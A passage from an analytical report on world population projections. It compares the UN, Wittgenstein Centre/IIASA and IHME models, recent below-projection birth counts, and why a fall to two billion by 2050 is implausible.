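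The momentum variant also holds death rates at their 2024 level and stops all migration, so only the population's age structure can change its size. By comparing this variant with others, UN staff attributed 1.4 billion of the growth by 2054 to momentum and 0.3 billion to falling death rates. The difference between medium-path and replacement fertility accounts for only about 2 per cent of the growth.

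### Does very low fertility recover?

Critics of the UN's method most often object that it projects a rise in fertility, without good reason, in countries where women now have far fewer than two children. In the 63 countries whose populations have already peaked, the medium projection has the total fertility rate rising gradually to 1.4 by 2100, with a 95 per cent range of 1.2 to 1.8. If every country stayed at its current level, the group's rate in 2100 would be a quarter of a child lower.

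The United Nations acknowledges that such recoveries are "not universal", citing several demographers who have made the point. Its staff also take seriously the "low fertility trap" hypothesis that people who grow up among very small families come to want small families themselves. For countries with long spells of low fertility and no sign of an upturn, they project that fertility will stay low in the near future.

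UN demographers give three reasons for expecting fertility to rise later on. Fertility has recovered in many countries in Europe and East Asia after falling below two children per woman. Continued progress towards gender equality and better prospects for young people should make it easier to have children. And in several low-fertility countries, women have fewer children than they expected because of childcare costs, long working hours or an unequal share of the housework.

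The historical argument has a selection problem. UN staff estimate the long-run level only from countries that have had an upturn, which leaves out South Korea and can bias the estimate upward. The bias is limited because the test for an upturn is loose. Hong Kong, Macao and mainland China all passed it, although Hong Kong's TFR was below 0.75 in 2024, Macao's was 0.68 and China's is about one. Their later falls are included in the data and lower the estimated levels.

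The argument from people's unmet wishes for children is weaker. It shows that fertility could rise if the obstacles went away, but gives little evidence that they will. The UN projects only a small rise in any case. Its model gives China and South Korea no more than a 0.1 per cent chance of returning to 2.1 children per woman within 30 years.

The dispute makes almost no difference to the projected population in 2050. Births in the 63 countries should fall from about 15 million a year in 2024 to 11 million in 2054, for a total of about 340 million by mid-2050. If the whole quarter-child gap opened immediately instead of by 2100, births would be about 18 per cent lower, and the world would have some 60 million fewer people in 2050, or 0.6 per cent of the total. The effect grows in the second half of the century and becomes large after 2100, when more of the world has low fertility.

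The UN's other big assumption is that fertility will keep falling where it is still high. This assumption has more effect by 2050 and works in the opposite direction. In sub-Saharan Africa's growing countries, the 95 per cent interval for 2100 runs from 2.7 to 4.5 billion people. UN demographers say that fertility there could fall faster than projected if girls' schooling and access to contraception improve more quickly than in the past. If the use of contraception stalls, the projections will be too low.

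Other teams model schooling and contraception explicitly and project smaller populations for 2100, though their projections agree with the UN's until about 2050. Registered births in some countries are also lower than the UN's figures, but the shortfall is tiny compared with the drop of billions that the claim requires.

### What the prediction intervals leave out

The intervals are slightly too narrow because they account for uncertainty about past fertility, but not about the size of today's population or past death and migration rates. For a country that last held a census before 2009, the true uncertainty is clearly larger than the published range.

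The treatment of disasters matters far more for the two-billion claim. UN demographers fit their models to the years from 1950 onwards, which leaves out both world wars and the 1918 influenza. In every year since then, the world's population has grown. The period did include many disasters, and UN staff went to some trouble to count them. They found excess deaths from conflict, famine, epidemics or natural disasters in 7,306 country-years, or 41 per cent of all those between 1950 and 2023. The total is about 66 million:

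| Cause | Excess deaths, 1950–2023 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Famines | 20.6 |
| Conflicts | 20.5 |
| COVID-19 | 18.5 |
| Natural disasters, including other epidemics | 6.5 |

That is about as many people as now die in an ordinary year. Even models fitted to this entire record would give little sign of a disaster that kills billions.

UN staff include deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic in their estimates of past populations, but they left out 2020 to 2023 when fitting the life-expectancy model and assumed that every country was back on its pre-pandemic path in 2024. They also treat changes in life expectancy of more than five years in a single year as outliers. In five places where a recent crisis had lowered life expectancy, including Syria, Libya and the Palestinian territories, they adjusted the figures for 2024 and 2025 so that projected life expectancy recovers.

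These choices are sensible for planning schools and pensions, since carrying a pandemic's death rates forward to 2100 would have been absurd. But in the resulting projections, every crisis ends and no new one strikes the whole world. Because the simulations don't link countries' life expectancies, a bad year in one country usually coincides with ordinary years elsewhere, and the world total barely changes.

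The width of the interval does not measure the chance of a catastrophe, because the calculation leaves out the only kind of event that could bring the population down to two billion. If the range for 2054 is about 0.3 billion on either side of the medium projection, its standard deviation is roughly 0.15 billion, and two billion people would be some 50 standard deviations below the middle. The probability implied by that distance is indistinguishable from zero, but it does not account for catastrophes. Even apart from this omission, 2,000 simulations cannot measure a probability much smaller than 1 in 2,000.

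Let C stand for a global catastrophe before 2050, and N for the population in that year in billions. The probability that the claim is right is then

$$P(N<2) = P(C)\,P(N<2 \mid C) + P(\text{no } C)\,P(N<2 \mid \text{no } C)$$

According to the UN's projections, the chance that the population will fall below two billion by 2050 without a catastrophe is practically zero. The overall chance is therefore roughly the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it would kill enough people. World Population Prospects 2024 does not estimate either of these.

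## Projections based on schooling, contraception and expert opinion

The UN's fertility model extends past trends without using their causes. Two other groups try to include these causes. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna and its partner IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna, divide each country's population by schooling and ask demographers how birth and death rates will change. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle predicts family size from women's schooling and access to contraception.

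### Projecting people by schooling

In most countries, women with more schooling have fewer children. *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024), which contains the Vienna group's current figures, estimates that at 2020–25 rates, Nigerian women who never went to school have 6.3 children on average, those who finished upper secondary school have 3.9, and those who studied further have 3.2. In Finland the figure is 1.3 at every level of schooling.

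A country's TFR can therefore fall because more of its women have been to school. If half of a country's women have no schooling, half have finished upper secondary school, and both groups have children at the Nigerian rates, the TFR is 0.5 × 6.3 + 0.5 × 3.9, or 5.1. If a fifth of the next generation have no schooling and the rest finish upper secondary, the TFR falls to 4.4, even though the rate within each group is unchanged.

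KC and colleagues start from the UN's 2020 population estimates for 200 countries. Using censuses and surveys, they divide each age group into six levels of education, from no schooling to post-secondary. For 15 countries without such data, they use the pattern of similar neighbours. They then project each population in five-year steps with the cohort-component method, using separate birth, death and migration rates for each level. At each step, some people between 15 and 34 move up a level. In the medium scenario, the share who do so follows the average historical experience of all countries. The share of people aged 25 or over who have finished upper secondary school rises from 44 per cent in 2020 to 64 per cent in 2050.

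Schooling matters less to the medium scenario than this description suggests. KC and colleagues first set each country's overall TFR from what expert demographers expect, then adjust the rates for each level of schooling until the births add up to that TFR. Faster or slower progress in schooling changes the number of births only in their other scenarios.

### What the experts assumed

Those expectations come from a 2010–11 survey of demographers, which the Vienna group combined with an analysis of trends up to 2010 to produce a TFR for each country in 2050. In countries where fertility was already low, KC and colleagues draw a straight line from recent fertility to that value, in some cases through a value for 2030. After 2050, every country's TFR moves slowly towards 1.75, reaching it in 2200. This requires a large fall in Niger and more than a doubling in South Korea. For China, the group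 estimates a TFR of 1.1 in 2022 and projects a rise to 1.2 in 2030 and 1.4 in 2050.

The group also draws a line for life expectancy, from the UN's estimates for 2015–19 to the levels that experts agreed on for the end of the century. The high-mortality version subtracts one year of life expectancy per decade, and the low-mortality version adds one. The projections include about 20 million excess deaths from COVID-19 and then, like the UN's, assume a full recovery.

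Experts can consider things that past data don't show, such as a new family policy. But their judgement is hard to test, gives no prediction interval, and goes out of date. In 2023 the European Commission's research centre, the UN Population Division and IIASA surveyed demographers again. The respondents expected fertility to fall more slowly in high-fertility countries than current projections assume, and to stay very low in many low-fertility countries instead of recovering. Slower declines in places like Nigeria would raise the world total, while lasting low fertility in places like China would reduce it. KC and colleagues say the next round of projections should take these answers into account.

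The group still sorts countries into high and low fertility by their position in 2005–10, because redoing the assumptions would be complicated. Puerto Rico therefore counts as a high-fertility country, even though its total fertility rate was 0.92 in 2020.

The medium projection has risen with each edition. The 2013 edition projected 9.2 billion people in 2050 and 9.0 billion in 2100. The 2023 update projects 9.59 billion in 2050, a peak of 10.13 billion in 2080 and 9.89 billion in 2100. Child deaths in Africa had fallen faster than expected and births had fallen more slowly, so the update starts with 200 million more people in 2020 than the 2013 edition had projected. The UN has meanwhile lowered its projection for 2100, and the gap between the UN projection and the medium projection for that year has shrunk from about 1.9 billion to 0.3 billion.

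### The five SSPs

The Vienna group's figures are the population part of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Climate researchers use these five scenarios to study how hard it would be to cut emissions or adapt to warming in differently developing worlds. IIASA's *Update of the human core of the SSPs* calls SSP2 the most likely path from today's perspective, so it serves as a forecast. The other four explore possibilities. The Wittgenstein Centre lists the settings behind each one:

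| Pathway | Schooling | Fertility | Mortality | Population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, rapid development | Expands quickly | Low | Low | 7.4 |
| SSP2, medium | Follows the average historical path | Medium | Medium | 9.9 |
| SSP3, stalled development | Children move up through school at 2020 rates | High | High | 14.5 |
| SSP4, inequality | Unequal within countries | High in high-fertility countries, low elsewhere | High in high-fertility countries, medium elsewhere | 13.3 |
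| SSP5, conventional development | Expands quickly | Low | Low | About 7.4 |

SSP5 differs from SSP1 mainly in having twice as much migration, which hardly affects the world total. "Low" fertility means birth rates 20 per cent below the medium path until 2040 and 25 per cent below it from 2060. In SSP1 and SSP5, the reduction is half as large in countries where fertility is already low.

SSP1, the most hopeful scenario, produces the smallest population. Girls stay in school, fewer children die, and world population peaks in 2050 at a little under 8.5 billion, more than four times the claimed maximum of two billion. SSP3, a scenario of poverty and closed borders, produces the largest population because poor schooling keeps birth rates high, while its "high" mortality only slows the rise in life expectancy. A projection of collapse from worsening conditions would have to assume far higher death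 rates than any of the SSPs do.

The SSPs also cannot show whether climate change might cause such a collapse. Climate researchers use these population projections in their models, but the resulting warming does not raise the projected death rates. KC and colleagues say that adding such feedbacks would make future rounds more relevant. Pielke, an American writer on climate policy, argues that scenarios so widely used in climate research should not depend on a single institution and a small group of researchers.

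### How IHME forecasts family size

IHME's *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset and colleagues, 2020) forecasts completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the age of 50. This measure is steadier than the TFR because it doesn't fall when women have their children later. In countries with fertility below replacement, the TFR rose in 29 per cent of yearly observations between 1965 and 2017, while completed fertility rose in only 14 per cent. Many apparent recoveries in the TFR were therefore changes in when women had children.

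In simplified notation, the model is

$$C_{l,c} = \beta_0 + s(E_{l,c}) + \beta_1 M_{l,c} + \eta_{l,c}$$

C is the completed fertility of women born in year c in country l. E is their average number of years of schooling at age 25, and s is a smooth curve that IHME fitted to past data. M is met need for contraception at age 25, meaning the share of women using modern methods among those who are fertile, sexually active and don't want a child soon. The last term, η, is the part of fertility that schooling and contraception don't explain. The two variables account for 80.5 per cent of the variation between countries and over 48 years.

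To forecast births, IHME researchers first project schooling and met need for contraception, giving more weight to recent changes. They use the equation to estimate how many children each cohort of women will have, spread those births over the mothers' ages, and run the cohort-component method. If all women had 16 years of schooling and 95 per cent had access to contraception, the model's world TFR would settle at 1.41, below the 1.75 that the Vienna group assumes.

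IHME also modelled deaths by cause. In its model, death rates depend on a country's level of development, dozens of risk factors such as smoking, and a term for unexplained trends. Better schooling therefore lowers deaths as well as births, but its effect on deaths is small. World life expectancy in 2100 ranges from 79.9 years in the scenario with the slowest progress in schooling and contraception to 81.4 in the one with the fastest.

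### The 2020 forecast

In IHME's reference scenario, its best guess, world population peaks at 9.73 billion in 2064 and falls to 8.79 billion in 2100, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.8 to 11.8 billion. The UN's projection at the time had 10.9 billion in 2100 and no peak before then. In The Lancet's press release *World population likely to shrink after mid-century* (2020), IHME's director Christopher Murray said that growth throughout the century was no longer the most likely outcome. The UN has since also projected a peak this century, twenty years later than IHME's.

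Almost all of the gap between the IHME and UN population forecasts for 2100 came from births. IHME forecast 2.17 billion fewer births than the UN between 2017 and 2100, and only 82 million fewer deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 702 million of the population difference in 2100 and South Asia for 584 million.

IHME also projected population under different rates of progress in schooling and contraception. If every country progressed at the 15th percentile of the rates seen in 1990–2017, the world would have 13.6 billion people in 2100 and still be growing. At the 85th percentile it would have 7.7 billion, and at the 99th 6.9 billion. The lowest projection for 2100, 6.29 billion, assumes that every country meets the UN's 2030 goals of secondary schooling and contraception for all. In that scenario the population peaks in 2046, so in 2050 it is still above 6.29 billion, more than three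 times the claimed maximum of two billion. Even the lower bound of its 95 per cent interval for 2100 is 4.8 billion.

IHME's forecasts also leave out food shortages. The researchers acknowledge that Niger, Chad and South Sudan might be unable to support their forecast populations, which total 377 million in 2100. Those numbers could be far too high, but correcting them would lower the world total by 4 per cent at most.

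### What changed in 2024

IHME published new fertility forecasts in March 2024, in *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*. The researchers added child mortality and population density on habitable land to the model. They averaged three versions of the equation, with two, three and four variables. They also lowered the floor on completed fertility from 1 child to 0.7.

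IHME also made a less visible change to how it forecasts the part of fertility its model doesn't explain. In 2020, it treated this part as a random walk, whose best forecast is its latest value, so a country where women had more children than their schooling would predict was projected to keep that excess until 2100. Vollset and colleagues themselves called this a strong assumption. In the 2024 model, the unexplained part fades over time.

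The new forecast of the world TFR is 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100, compared with 1.66 for 2100 in the earlier forecast. Births fall from 129 million in 2021 to 112 million in 2050 and 72 million in 2100. Government support for parents would make little difference. IHME assumes that generous childcare and parental leave would add 0.2 children per woman, and finds that combining these policies with universal schooling and contraception would leave the TFR at 1.62 in 2100.

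The 2024 paper focuses on fertility, but its birth figures allow a rough estimate of the 2050 population. If births fall steadily between 2021 and 2050 and deaths follow SSP2, the world will have about 9.3 billion people, some 0.3 billion fewer than in SSP2.

### The demographers' objections

Demographers soon objected to the widely reported 2020 forecasts. Some wrote in Medical Xpress (2020) that they had signed a letter to The Lancet, which had published the work, because the models, data and assumptions had not had enough scrutiny. They also objected to the "doomsday scenario" in the media, since low fertility often reflects women's greater education and independence. They warned that alarm about low fertility might lead governments to restrict reproductive rights, a danger that IHME's paper also mentions. Teresa Castro Martín, a demographer at the Spanish National Research Council, told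 Science Media Centre Spain that other demographers had criticised the 2020 study for methodological inconsistencies.

Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomas Sobotka published their objections in The Lancet. Sobotka had expertise but also a rival method to defend, as a co-author of the Vienna group's projections. According to IHME's published reply, *Trends in population health and demography* (Vollset, Smith and colleagues, 2021), they argued that the fertility model relies on uncertain future pathways and that the mortality forecasts are too pessimistic.

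A real weakness of models that use schooling and contraception is that they need forecasts of both up to 2100, and errors in those forecasts carry over into the fertility projections. IHME's researchers accept this drawback, but point out that the UN's approach relies on its own assumption that whatever drove fertility down in the past will keep doing so at a similar pace.

It is harder to establish how much schooling and contraception reduced family size, because they spread while incomes rose, cities grew and fewer children died. Any of these changes could also have reduced family size, and a close fit to past data cannot separate their effects. The model may therefore overstate the effect of schooling. Adding child mortality and population density in 2024 reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

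IHME defends its model mainly on the accuracy of its forecasts. In 2020 the model had smaller errors on held-back data than the models the UN had used since 2012. In 2024 the researchers withheld the data for 2007 to 2021, forecast those years, and did better at every age than a forecast of no change. But a forecast of no change is easy to beat when world fertility is falling, as it was in that period. Such tests also provide little evidence about causation, because a model with the wrong causes can still forecast well while all the trends continue together. The reference forecast could still be accurate in that case, but the scenarios for faster schooling would be unreliable because they assume that sending more girls to school would itself reduce births.

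The baseline data are also in doubt, because IHME's own estimates of current fertility sometimes differ widely from official figures. For Moldova in 2017, Vollset and colleagues estimate a TFR of 1.31, while KC and colleagues use 1.83, the average of the national statistics for 2015–19. Starting half a child too low or too high will make a country's projection wrong for decades. For China, which matters far more to the world total, the two groups' figures are close, at 1.53 and 1.5. IHME's researchers replied that their data and models were transparent, peer-reviewed and in line with the published guidelines for reporting health estimates, though transparency only makes errors easier to find and doesn't rule them out.

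Some of the country results are hard to believe. In the 2020 forecast, Samoa's TFR is still 4.47 in 2100, and its population grows from 200,000 to just over a million, with an interval from 80,000 to 3.6 million. This is probably because the random walk preserved Samoa's unusually high fertility for 80 years. The 2024 forecast lowers Samoa's TFR in 2100 to 2.57 and Bhutan's from 1.35 to 0.69, which is below South Korea's TFR of 0.82 in 2021. Countries this small have almost no effect on the world total, but their results show how much a few modelling choices can change a long-range forecast.

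Vollset and colleagues replied that mortality "has almost no effect on population" and that their forecasts might be too optimistic given rising obesity. Their comparison with the UN supports them for ordinary changes in life expectancy. The argument doesn't extend to the two-billion claim, which depends on death rates far outside those in IHME's model.

Gietel-Basten (2022) later argued in a Dutch demographic bulletin that demographers too often present projections to policymakers as a technical exercise and should also help them interpret the results.

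### The three projections compared

IHME's 2050 figure in this table is an estimate based on its 2020 forecast. A smooth curve from 7.64 billion people in 2017 to the forecast peak of 9.73 billion in 2064 passes through about 9.5 billion in 2050.

| Projection | 2050 (billions) | 2100 (billions) | Long-run TFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, medium projection (2024) | 9.7 | 10.2 | 1.62 in 2100, averaged over 39 low-fertility countries |
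| IIASA and the Wittgenstein Centre, SSP2 (2023 update) | 9.6 | 9.9 | 1.75 in every country by 2200 |
| IHME, reference scenario (2020) | About 9.5 | 8.8 | 1.41 with 16 years of schooling and near-universal contraception |

The central projections are about 0.2 billion apart in 2050 and 1.4 billion apart in 2100. With the alternative scenarios included, the 2100 figures run from 6.3 to 14.5 billion. The UN and IHME intervals overlap a good deal. The UN's 10.2 billion is well inside IHME's 95 per cent interval, while IHME's 8.8 billion is just below the UN interval's lower bound of 9.0 billion.

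The Vienna group projects a smaller population than the UN does, despite assuming a higher long-run total fertility rate. Its projected rate doesn't reach 1.75 until 2200, and it has usually projected a faster fertility decline in sub-Saharan Africa than the UN has.

The three groups' totals for 2050 are close because all three start with almost the same population, including nearly all the women who will have children by then. Lowering the world's TFR by 0.1 from 2025 onward would reduce the 2050 total by about 150 million. IHME calculates that a difference of 0.1 in countries' long-run fertility levels changes the 2100 total by about 500 million.

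The effect grows because fewer births now mean fewer mothers later. With replacement at 2.1, a TFR of 1.75 makes each generation 83 per cent as large as the one before, and a TFR of 1.41 makes it 67 per cent as large. After two generations, or about 60 years, the figures are 69 and 45 per cent.

The two groups' projections for India diverge mainly after 2050. The Vienna group projects 1.62 billion Indians in 2050, and IHME projects a peak of 1.61 billion in 2048. By 2100, the Vienna group projects 1.39 billion and IHME 1.09 billion. For Pakistan in 2100, the Vienna group projects 491 million and IHME 248 million. Together, India and Pakistan account for about half of the 1.1 billion difference between the groups' world totals that year.

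## Birth counts that run below the projections

Governments have counted two more years of births since the WPP 2024 projections began, and many of the totals are lower than the UN expected. Some economists conclude that world population will peak almost thirty years earlier than the UN projects, at about nine billion.

### Recent births in South Korea, China and Mexico

The UN's projections for South Korea have been first too high and then too low. The UN once projected 350,000 births there for 2023, but parents registered 230,000, according to *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Thompson's interview with Fernández-Villaverde. By WPP 2024 the UN had lowered its projections, and it gives South Korea a TFR of 0.76 for 2026, in figures compiled by the Japanese bank MUFG (2026). But births had already begun to recover. Aris reports that they reached about 255,000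 in 2025 and that the TFR rose for a second year to around 0.8, slightly above the UN's projection for 2026.

China's government counted about 7.9 million births in 2025, 17 per cent fewer than in 2024. Part of that drop reversed a small rise in 2024, a Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. China's total fertility rate is now about 0.93, below the UN's projection of 1.03 for 2026. At the UN's rate, China would have had roughly 0.8 million more births. When the government eased its limits on family size in 2016, the birth rate rose briefly and then fell below its earlier level, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming*.

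The gap is widest in some middle-income countries. Mexico's TFR was about 1.51 in 2025, and Brazil's 1.52, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news summary of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper. The table also includes the United States, from Thompson's interview, and Turkey, from *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The UN's rates for these countries change little from year to year, so a mismatch of a year or two hardly affects the comparison.

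| Country | Recorded or estimated TFR | UN projection for 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 0.80 (2025) | 0.76 | 5% above |
| United States | 1.57 (latest) | 1.62 | 3% below |
| Brazil | 1.52 (2025) | 1.59 | 4% below |
| Turkey | 1.48 (2024) | 1.62 | 9% below |
| China | About 0.93 (2025) | 1.03 | 10% below |
| Mexico | 1.51 (2025) | 1.85 | 18% below |

Colombia's fertility rate has fallen even more steeply, to 1.06 children per woman in 2024 and 1.01 in 2025. Fernández-Villaverde wrote his doctoral thesis on falling fertility in 2001, when Colombian women were having almost three children each. He told Thompson that at the time he would have guessed a rate of 1.7 or 1.8 for 2026.

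Aris reports from the same paper that 37 countries together recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. That is 1.2 per cent of the world's births, enough to lower the world TFR from the UN's 2.23 to about 2.20. If births fell short by the same number every year until 2050, the world would have about 40 million fewer people than the UN projects, or 0.4 per cent.

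### Whether the world is already below replacement

In *Terra Incognita*, a paper for the Annual Review of Economics, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that the world's total fertility rate in 2026 is at most 2.19. They replaced the UN's numbers with newer birth statistics, especially from Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. They put the world replacement rate at about 2.20, so their estimate is just below replacement, while the UN's is just above it.

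The two economists warn against treating 2026 as the definite year that world fertility fell below replacement, since the gap is a few hundredths of a child per woman and the data could easily be wrong by more than that. Fernández-Villaverde's own dates have varied accordingly. In an August 2024 article for the Spectator, *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* (Fernández-Villaverde 2024), he calculated that the world was already below replacement. He told Thompson that the year was 2023, give or take one. In November 2026, he wrote in *The Luxury of Children* (Fernández-Villaverde 2026) that it had happened "last year".

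The replacement threshold is uncertain too. Nicholas Eberstadt, a political economist at the American Enterprise Institute, puts it at 2.18 for the world in a paper with Norrick. If he is right, a TFR of 2.19 would still be above replacement. Either way, population momentum will keep the total growing for decades. The peak depends mainly on how far fertility falls once it is below replacement.

### The single-factor model

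To find out what is driving fertility down, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a single-factor model to data for 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. Models of this kind split each country's TFR into a part that all countries share and a part of its own. In general form:

$$f_{i,t} = \lambda_i F_t + \tau_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

f is the TFR of country i in year t. F is the common factor, which has one value for the whole world each year, and λ sets how strongly a country's TFR responds to it. τ is the country's own trend, and ε is the remainder. If a new contraceptive reached every country in the same year, F would fall and each country's TFR would fall in proportion to its λ. If fertility fell in Thailand alone, the fall would appear in Thailand's τ.

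They found that the common factor peaked in 1978 and has declined since. The country trends account for today's falls. 219 of the 236 point downward, and none of them is levelling off. The steepest include those of Thailand, China, Tunisia, Algeria and Iran.

The 219 countries could still share a reason for having fewer children, because the model's common factor follows a single timetable. If one cause, such as television or paid work for women, reached Thailand in the 1970s and Guatemala in the 2000s, it would appear in the model as two national trends. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect a shared cause. The data are also limited because many poor countries have no complete yearly birth records going back to 1950, only estimates that smooth over the gaps, which can make a decline look steadier than it was.

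They propose "modernity itself" as the cause, meaning a society of large organisations and formal credentials that makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. They present this as a conjecture, reached largely by elimination, and their model doesn't test it. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than cause it, and that higher housing prices have an ambiguous effect because they make owners richer and renters poorer.

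They add that children come in whole numbers, so it takes "very little" to move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3. Among ten women, for example, one might have no children, two have one, five have two and two have three, for a total of 18. If five of the women each had one child fewer, the total would be 13. None of them would have made a drastic choice, but half would have a smaller family, which is more than "very little" suggests.

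### Eberstadt and Norrick's birth crash

Eberstadt and Norrick reached similar conclusions three months earlier. In *Peak Human Is Coming Sooner Than You Think* (2026), an essay for The Free Press, they argued that demographers had wrongly expected every region to settle at a little over two births per woman. Later in May, they set out the evidence in a working paper, *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* (2026). They see "no hints yet" of how low fertility will go or whether it will recover.

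The most striking comparisons use birth counts, which don't depend on estimates of women's ages. Italy's births peaked in 1887, and the 2025 total was 28.3 per cent of that peak. France's births peaked in 1828. China may now have fewer births than at any time since the early 1700s. These counts show how small the newest generations are, but they are low partly because decades of low fertility have left fewer women to have children.

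A country may not need to become rich, urban or well educated before its fertility falls below replacement. Nepal and Myanmar are poor and largely rural, Iran is a theocracy, and Brazil never had a national family planning programme, yet all four have below-replacement fertility. If fertility can fall so far without much schooling, the schooling-based projections from Vienna and Seattle may overestimate births in poor countries.

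Fertility among Jewish women in Israel rose from about 2.4 children each in 1995 to 3.1 in 2024. No other rich democracy has had a similar rise in fertility.

Norrick co-wrote both papers, and both draw on the same recent birth statistics, so they should not count as two independent findings.

### Late and incomplete registration

Some parents register a birth months or years late, and some never do. A provisional total for 2025 will therefore usually rise, so comparing it with the UN's figure can exaggerate the shortfall. The UN's figures allow for missed births, so they should be higher than the raw count wherever registration is incomplete.

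This objection is strongest in a country like Mexico. If Mexico's true TFR were the UN's 1.85, a recorded rate of 1.51 would mean that the records had missed 18 per cent of births. That is a lot, but late registration could account for part of it. The objection has almost no force in South Korea, where registration is close to complete and the UN's earlier projection was much too high.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick can also reply that an incomplete register distorts the level of fertility more than its trend. If a register misses a tenth of births every year, the recorded rate will be too low but will fall as fast as the real one. Registration would have to worsen in dozens of countries at once to create a false decline.

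Fernández-Villaverde also told Thompson that the UN's figures are high because an institution that spent 60 years warning of a population bomb finds it hard to announce that there isn't one. This is speculation about motives, and it fits the UN's record poorly. UN demographers have already lowered their projection for 2100, and their current figure for South Korea is too low.

### Births postponed or forgone

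Demographers use a standard formula to correct the TFR for postponed births:

$$\text{adjusted TFR} = \frac{\text{TFR}}{1-r}$$

Here r is the number of years by which the average age at childbirth rises each year. If r is 0.1, a TFR of 1.5 becomes 1.67 after adjustment. Postponement can therefore lower the TFR considerably, but it can't explain the whole gap below 2.1 in the countries with the lowest rates. Raising China's 0.93 to 2.1 would require an r of 0.56, meaning that the average age at childbirth rose by more than five years every decade.

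Completed fertility provides better evidence because postponement does not distort it. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), Kearney and Levine found that completed families have shrunk in rich countries and that more women remain childless. They attribute this to "shifting priorities", as parenthood has become less central to adult life. Geruso and Spears, using the same kind of measure in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), conclude that no society has yet restored replacement fertility after losing it. Yearly rates look slightly more hopeful. IHME counted 47 countries and territories where the TFR had risen from a low point below replacement, but only three had returned to above replacement.

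Only women born before about 1980 have certainly finished having children, so this evidence is weakest for the sudden recent falls in Colombia and Mexico, which largely reflect the choices of younger women. Because some of these women may be delaying births, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound, but not much more without a large change in society. On whether very low fertility will recover, they write, "We do not know," in concluding remarks that Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*. Their best guesses for the long run are a TFR of about 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in Northern Europe, with perhaps 1.8 in very religious societies.

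Surveys of young people suggest that China will make up little of its shortfall in births later. Thompson cites one in which the share of young Chinese women who wanted no children rose from about 5 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2023. Some of these women will change their minds, and a rise this large in eleven years may partly reflect changes in who was surveyed or what they were asked.

### The uncertainty about Africa

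Sub-Saharan Africa has about a third of the world's births and some of its poorest birth records. Two dozen countries there have a TFR of 4 or more, and half of those have 5 or more, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* gives Africa as a whole a TFR of 4.1, about 5 per cent above the 3.89 in INED's table for 2026.

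An error of 5 per cent in the UN's estimate of births in sub-Saharan Africa would be enough to settle the dispute over whether world fertility is below replacement. If the UN has overestimated those births by 5 per cent, the world has 1.7 per cent fewer births than the UN estimates, and the world TFR is 2.19 instead of 2.23. If it has underestimated them by as much, the TFR is about 2.27. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect overestimates in some African countries and see signs that fertility there is falling faster. Eberstadt and Norrick say South Africa is dropping below replacement about now. But the demographers surveyed in 2023 expected fertility in high-fertility countries to fall more slowly than current projections assume.

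By 2050 the region should have almost 40 per cent of the world's births, so the uncertainty will grow. Even if the UN's figures for African births turn out 10 per cent too high in every year until then, the projected world population for 2050 would be only about 0.1 billion lower.

### How far to extend the recent fall

The UN's figure for the world's total fertility rate fell by 12 per cent in the ten years to 2023, to 2.25, and the UN expects it still to be 2.2 in 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*. For that to happen, the annual decline would have to slow from about 0.03 to less than 0.01. One reason to expect some slowing is that a growing share of the world's women live in Africa. The other is the UN's assumption that very low fertility will stop falling or recover.

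Critics of the low forecasts rightly say that nobody should extend a ten-year trend indefinitely. If the world TFR kept falling by 0.03 a year, it would reach zero before 2100. Extending the trend only to 2050 is much more plausible. The TFR would fall from 2.19 to 1.47, slightly above Europe's present 1.41. Its average over those years would be about 15 per cent below the UN's, giving a population of roughly 9.2 billion in 2050.

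Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that he and the UN are "fighting about the second decimal". Their figures for the present TFR differ by only 0.04, but their projections differ by much more. He also says that his path coincides with the UN's low variant, which has half a child fewer per woman than the medium variant. The early peak therefore depends much more on fertility continuing to fall than on the births already missing from today's projections.

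*Peak human*, a magazine commentary, takes a middle course. It continues current trends for ten more years and then applies the UN's assumptions.

| Path | Peak population (billions) | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN medium projection | 10.29 | 2084 |
| Current trends for ten more years, then the UN's assumptions | 9.6 | 2065 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | About 9 | About 2056 |
| UN low variant | 8.95 | 2053 |

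The record of the past few years supports a population path below the UN's medium projection but doesn't yet show how far below. South Korea is a reason for caution in both directions, since the UN overestimated births there while fertility was falling and underestimated them once it began to rise.

### What the low path means for 2050

In 2050 the paths in the table are still close together, ranging from 8.9 billion people in the UN's low variant to 9.7 billion in its medium projection. Even if the critics are right on every disputed point, the population would be at most about 0.8 billion below the medium projection, while the two-billion claim requires it to be 7.7 billion below.

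All four paths also put the 2050 population above today's 8.3 billion. The economists who expect the earliest peak disagree with the UN about when it will come and how high it will be. Low fertility alone would not reduce the population to two billion until long after 2100.

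## Projections to 2300

World population might fall to two billion sometime after 2100, depending on how low fertility goes and whether it stays there. A short formula gives rough dates, and full projections to 2300 by several teams of demographers show where the formula is inaccurate.

### The arithmetic of generations

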